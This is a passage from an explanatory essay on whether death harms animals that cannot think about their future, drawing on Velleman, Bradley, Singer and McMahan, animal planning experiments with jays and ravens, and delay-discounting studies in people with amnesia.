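Velleman assumes that a cow cannot think of itself as existing over time, so it cannot care which sequence of good and bad moments it has. He also holds that nothing can be good in itself for a creature that cannot care about it. It follows that no sequence of moments is good or bad for the cow. Its good moments do not add up to anything, "not even to zero", because even simply adding them would impose a judgement with no basis in the cow's point of view.

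He concludes that death cannot harm a cow. A dead cow no longer exists, so being dead cannot make it badly off at any moment. An early death does not reduce the value of the cow's life either, because on this view its life as a whole has no value for it. Pain can still harm the cow while the pain lasts.

In *Is Death Bad for a Cow?*, Bradley replies with two futures for a cow. In one, someone tortures it constantly until it dies. In the other, it is happy and free. Velleman can say that the happy future contains better moments, but not that it is a better future for the cow, which Bradley finds absurd.

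A supporter of Velleman could answer that torture is bad for the cow at every moment, which is reason enough to prevent it. This works when one future is better at every moment, but in many choices neither is. A vet's injection may hurt for a few seconds but prevent a week of pain from an infected foot. To judge that the injection is good for the cow, the vet has to weigh a moment against a week, and Velleman's view gives her no way to do that. He is right that nothing in the cow's outlook shows whether two good hours are exactly twice as good as one. But a sensible way of combining moments can leave that open and still rule out some conclusions, such as that an extra day of pain would improve the week.

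Bradley also offers a way to keep what is plausible in Velleman's principle. A school class's happiness is good because each child's happiness is good, and the class itself doesn't have to care about anything. In the same way, a cow's week can be good because its moments are good. A life that is good as a story of struggle and success is different, because its value doesn't come from its separate parts. Perhaps only a creature that can think about its whole life can have that kind of good. If so, a cow's life couldn't be good in that way, but the cow would still have better and worse futures.

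An opposite challenge comes from Ben Bramble, who argues, as Višak reports in *How to Resist Bramble's Arguments Against Temporal Well-Being?*, that nobody is well or badly off at any particular time and that only whole lives go well or badly. Višak rejects this. If Bramble were right about moments and Velleman were right that a cow's life has no value as a whole, nothing could be good or bad for a cow, and torture would do it no harm. Anyone who finds that unbelievable has to reject at least one of the two views.

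### Wanting to go on living

Singer (2011) uses a theory of preferences in *Taking Life* to reach a similar conclusion about killing. He distinguishes self-aware beings, who can want to go on living, from "merely conscious" beings, whose preferences are more immediate. A merely conscious being can want to escape pain, but it cannot want to be alive next year. Killing it instantly and painlessly would therefore frustrate none of its preferences.

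Singer compares such a death with sleep. A merely conscious animal expects nothing when it falls asleep and, when it wakes, is not aware of having existed before. If someone killed a group of these animals in their sleep and created an equal number of similar ones, this would make no difference from the animals' own perspective. He therefore regards merely conscious beings as "replaceable", meaning that a new and equally pleasant life can make up for the loss of an old one, although they still have an interest in avoiding pain. He adds that the argument would apply equally to humans at a similar mental level, and that it would not justify factory farming, where animals' lives seem to be more of a burden than a benefit.

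It is uncertain how many animals fit this description. Bradley imagines a cow that sees some grass and sets off to eat it, but a cannonball kills it on the way. He says the cow dies with its desire for the grass frustrated, even if it had no thought about staying alive. This desire may concern the future, if only because the cow expects to eat in a minute or so. But walking towards grass is weak evidence of this, since a rule like "walk towards anything green" would produce the same behaviour. The tests that separated goals from habits in rats give better evidence.

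Bradley's other reply is that death can deprive an individual of something good that it neither wants nor expects at the time. Suppose a person has lost all interest in life but would recover it within a few days and then enjoy many things. If she dies today, she loses those enjoyments, even though she did not want them today. A cow that dies may likewise lose the satisfaction of desires it would have had next summer.

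In *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2025) holds that the strength of an individual's present interest in a future good depends on how good it will be and on how strong the psychological connections are between the individual now and the individual at that later time. These connections can include memories, desires and character traits. A newborn baby has very few of them, so McMahan thinks it has only a very weak interest in continuing to live. Adults normally have a far stronger interest, and animals vary, so he draws no sharp line between animals that can lose a future and animals that cannot.

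He takes one supporting example from Bernard Williams. Someone learns that a procedure will erase all her memories, beliefs, desires and character traits over the next hour while leaving her conscious, and that torture will follow. It still seems rational for her to fear the torture. If so, future pain can matter to her now even though almost nothing will connect her to the person who feels it. The same may be true of an animal that will be in pain next week, whether or not it can think about next week.

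### Consequences for moral status

A being has moral status if how it is treated matters for the being's own sake. The cow that lives in the present and the heating controller that plans help show what different theories of moral status imply.

According to hedonists, only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. The cow's pain then matters as much as a person's equally intense pain, and the controller does not matter at all unless it feels something. Temporal depth matters only indirectly, because it changes how much a creature suffers. A person may dread an operation for weeks, but during a painful recovery she can tell herself that the pain will end. An animal without foresight does not feel that dread, but it also cannot comfort itself by expecting the pain to end.

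Hedonists disagree about killing. If we should maximise the total amount of pleasure, a new cow can replace a dead one, and the same seems true of people. Singer once favoured preference utilitarianism, which judges acts by how well they satisfy preferences, partly because he thought it could avoid this conclusion about people. McMahan argues that it doesn't, and notes that Singer has since become a hedonist.

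On a theory based on desires, the cow's present desires also count, such as its desire to get away from a dog. An early death frustrates more desires in a creature with plans, so killing it is usually worse. But the benefit of satisfying a desire depends on what desires are. Singer compares creating a desire to entering a debit in a ledger, and satisfying the desire only cancels the debit. He points out that people don't make themselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water.

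If Singer's comparison holds for all desires, the life of a cow whose every desire was satisfied would have only neutral value. McMahan objects that no human life could then be worth living, since nobody satisfies every desire. Singer adds to the theory a value that does not depend on preferences, and thinks that a universe of contented sheep would be better than one with no sentient life.

The controller is a difficult case for desire theories. If its goal of a warm room at seven o'clock counts as a desire that matters morally, its owner has at least a slight reason not to switch it off at three in the morning. Most people would deny that the owner has such a reason, because the controller does not care about the room. If they are right, something other than temporal depth must make a desire matter.

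Some followers of Immanuel Kant base moral status on agency, the capacity to choose ends and act for reasons. If agency requires planning, a cow without foresight and a newborn baby both have little or no moral status. Christine Korsgaard, also a Kantian, defends a broader view, on which animals matter because things can be good or bad for them from their own point of view. A theory that based moral status on planning alone would rank the heating controller above a cow in labour, which is a strong reason to reject it.

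These views can be combined. McMahan holds that moral status comes in degrees and depends on psychological capacities. In his view, there is a moral constraint against harming an animal that is not self-conscious, but the constraint against inflicting the same harm on a person is stronger.

### Which animals plan?

It is hard to show that an animal is considering its future. Migration may only be a response to a cue, and a cat that waits by a mouse hole is already hunting, as Science News explains in *Bird Plans*. Researchers therefore look for cases where an animal acts to meet a future need that differs from its present one. Some psychologists have proposed that only humans can do this, an idea known as the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis.

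In 2007, Raby and colleagues tested whether western scrub jays, which hide food and return for it later, can plan for the future. For six days, eight jays alternated between two compartments each morning. They got breakfast in one and no food for the first two hours in the other. On the sixth evening, the birds had their first chance to hide food in both compartments, and they hid more in the one where they had gone without breakfast.

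In a second experiment, the birds received peanuts in one compartment in the morning and dog kibble in the other. When they could hide both foods, they tended to put peanuts in the kibble compartment and kibble in the peanut compartment. Nicola Clayton, a member of the team, told Live Science that this suggested the birds had a sophisticated concept of past, present and future (*Birds, Like Humans, Can Plan Ahead*).

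The birds had never hidden food in these compartments and found it there the next morning, so they could not have learned a stored value for doing so. But they might have followed a rule such as "hide food where there has been little of it". Selection could have favoured this rule because it usually leaves food where the bird will need it. Jays also seem to have a strong innate urge to hide things, since they hide stones when they have no suitable food. Clayton's group later tried to distinguish planning from this kind of rule in Eurasian jays, but the birds spread their food evenly among the available places, which supported neither explanation.

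In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath tested five ravens on tasks unrelated to hiding food. The birds learned to use a stone tool to release food from a box, and to exchange a token with a person for food. Later, with no box in sight, each bird could choose one object from a tray that held the tool and several useless objects. In roughly four out of five trials, the birds had chosen the tool and could use it when the box came back 15 minutes later. They also succeeded after a 17-hour wait.

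Critics including Thomas Suddendorf pointed out that the ravens had already used the tool and the token to get food, so the birds might simply have liked those objects. In 2018 Johan Lind simulated a learner that stored values for objects and actions, much as the habitual rat does, and got results similar to the ravens'.

An experiment like the one with the rats could test whether the ravens use a model of future events. The birds could learn, in separate sessions without the tool, that the box no longer contains food. Only a bird that plans should then lose interest in the tool before trying it again.

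The rat at the lever passed such a test, so it may provide better evidence of foresight than the more famous birds, at least over short periods. But this does not show that the rat thought of the pellet as part of its own future. A cow could pass a similar test and still have no conception of its life as a whole.

### Choosing a later reward without imagining it

Certain kinds of amnesia show that even human foresight is not a single ability. Damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, can leave people unable to recall particular events from their past, and often they cannot imagine particular events in their future either. *The Missing Link Between Memory and Reinforcement Learning* describes an influential study by Hassabis and colleagues in which such patients could not usefully simulate events. One might expect them to live in the present and take whatever reward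 came first.

Psychologists measure how much people value later rewards by offering choices such as £80 now or £100 in 30 days. The value of a reward usually falls as the delay grows, which they call delay discounting. A common formula is

V = A/(1 + kD)

where V is the present value, A is the amount, D is the delay and k is the person's rate of discounting. If k is 0.01 per day, £100 in 30 days is worth about £77 now, so the person should take £80 today but turn down £70. If k is 0.05, the same £100 is worth only £40 now, and she should take either amount today.

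Kwan, Craver and colleagues gave choices of this kind to people with hippocampal amnesia, including a man known as K.C., who could not imagine future experiences. His discount rate was within the range of healthy people, and his choices were about as consistent as theirs, although he could not say how he would use the money or why he chose the later sum. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* summarises the work as showing that people who could not imagine the future in detail could still make decisions about it relatively normally.

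Imagination can still affect such choices. Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024) write in *A fragile effect* that imagining future events reliably makes people more patient, but in their own experiments, recalling past events had no reliable effect. *Gender-Specific Differences* cites a study in which healthy people became more patient when prompted to imagine spending a later reward, but people with hippocampal amnesia did not. Both groups discounted similarly without the prompts. Imagining the future therefore seems to be one influence on patience rather than a requirement for it.

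*Subjective Time in Dementia*, by contrast, reports that patients with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease discount later rewards more steeply when they have worse memory for events and less ability to imagine the future. But these conditions can affect much of the brain, so the loss of imagination may not be the cause. *Imagining Events Alternative to the Present Can Attenuate Delay Discounting* reports that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, also discount steeply. Patience may depend more on how the brain assigns value than on the ability to imagine vivid scenes.

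K.C.'s choices varied with the amount and the delay, so he must have used information about both, even if he could not imagine receiving the money. He could understand that £100 would arrive in a month and weigh this against a smaller sum today. He might also have relied on a general lesson from before his injury, such as "it pays to wait", but that lesson alone would have led him to take the later sum every time.

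Temporal depth therefore includes at least two abilities that can exist separately. One is representing that an outcome will happen later and using this to choose. The other is simulating what it would be like to be there. Friston's description of a system that simulates several futures could cover either. K.C.'s choices suggest that the first ability can be enough for a preference about the future, and perhaps for a goal. By the same reasoning, a cow that can't imagine tomorrow might still have expectations about it. But unlike a cow, K.C. had language, numbers and decades of knowledge about money, so the comparison is limited.

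Knowing that a reward will come later is also different from caring about one's life as a whole, the capacity that matters to Velleman. A person with amnesia may know from photographs and relatives how his life has gone, and want it to end well, without being able to remember or imagine a single day of it. Conversely, if a jay really does foresee a hungry morning in a particular compartment, it might have no idea that it has a life that could go well or badly.
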